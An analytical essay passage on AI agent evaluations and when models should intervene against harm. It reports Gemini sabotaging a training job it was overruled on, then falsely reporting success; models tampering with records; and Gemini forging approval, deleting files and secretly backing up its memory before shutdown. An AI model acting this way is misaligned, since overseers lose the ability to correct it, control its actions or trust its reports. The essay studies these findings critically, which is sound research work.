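The clearest case of concealment involved protecting an AI rather than a human. Gemini 3.1 Pro was helping to train a model and objected that the training would remove that model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader overruled it. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. It therefore replaced a key file with zeros, so the training seemed to run normally but didn't make the intended change. Gemini then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions.

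Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Most other models intervened less often, and almost always told the team when they did. Gemini had accounted for how people would respond to open resistance, much as Asimov's Machines account for disobedience.

These rates don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and refined their scenarios against particular models. Gemini's output in 12 of the 20 runs also included a remark that it might be in a test.

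### When a machine should intervene

The case for letting machines report wrongdoing is that there may be no human witnesses. A drug company that replaces its clerks with AI models removes the people who might have called a regulator.

Model developers have mostly decided against letting models intervene on their own initiative to prevent harm, as OpenAI did when it forbade its models to act as enforcers of law or morality. *SIGMA* (2026) reproduces a set of rules that includes the case of a model that discovers a huge financial fraud during a task. To intervene, the model would have to judge that its evidence is conclusive, that intervention is the best response, that the benefits outweigh the risk of being wrong, and that the case falls outside its normal instructions. If it has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each point, and the four are independent, its chance of being right on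 all of them is only 66 per cent. Under the rules, the model should generally raise concerns, ask questions or refuse to continue instead.

Refusing doesn't protect the patients, but it keeps the model from helping with the fraud and leaves a person to decide what happens next. Companies could protect patients better by giving models an approved way to report concerns to someone who isn't implicated, such as an independent compliance officer. A human would then check whether the company was hiding deaths or doing something harmless, such as selling sweets.

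### How close this is to a drive for control

Most of these interventions lack the central feature of Asimov's story, which is that the Machines keep every important decision for themselves. A model that emails a regulator leaves the decision to someone else. Byerley would have had much less reason for horror if a Machine had written to him about its worries over the Society for Humanity.

The models' behaviour is also too inconsistent to suggest a settled aim of preventing harm. In the same startup simulation where GPT-5.5 warned the investors, it tampered with company records for Marcus in 13 of 20 runs, and DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20.

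A few of the simulations come closer. In one, Gemini ran a company's computer security and was told to adopt any measures it thought would make the company harder to attack. It had also read that an upcoming review might restrict its autonomy. It installed unauthorised security measures, forged a manager's approval, and deleted files after learning that it could lose its access for making such changes. The protective task appeared alongside secrecy and an effort to keep power, but it is hard to tell whether the task caused them, because Gemini also secretly backed up its memory before a shutdown in another simulation, where it was a software contributor and had nobody to protect.

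A better experiment would compare protective goals with other goals. Researchers could give some agents a protective job, such as watching for fraud, and others an equally demanding job, such as cutting delivery times. Each agent would work in a company where nothing was wrong and have a chance to keep its passwords after the job ended. If the protective agents kept them more often, that would be evidence that a duty to prevent harm encourages machines to seek power more than other goals do.
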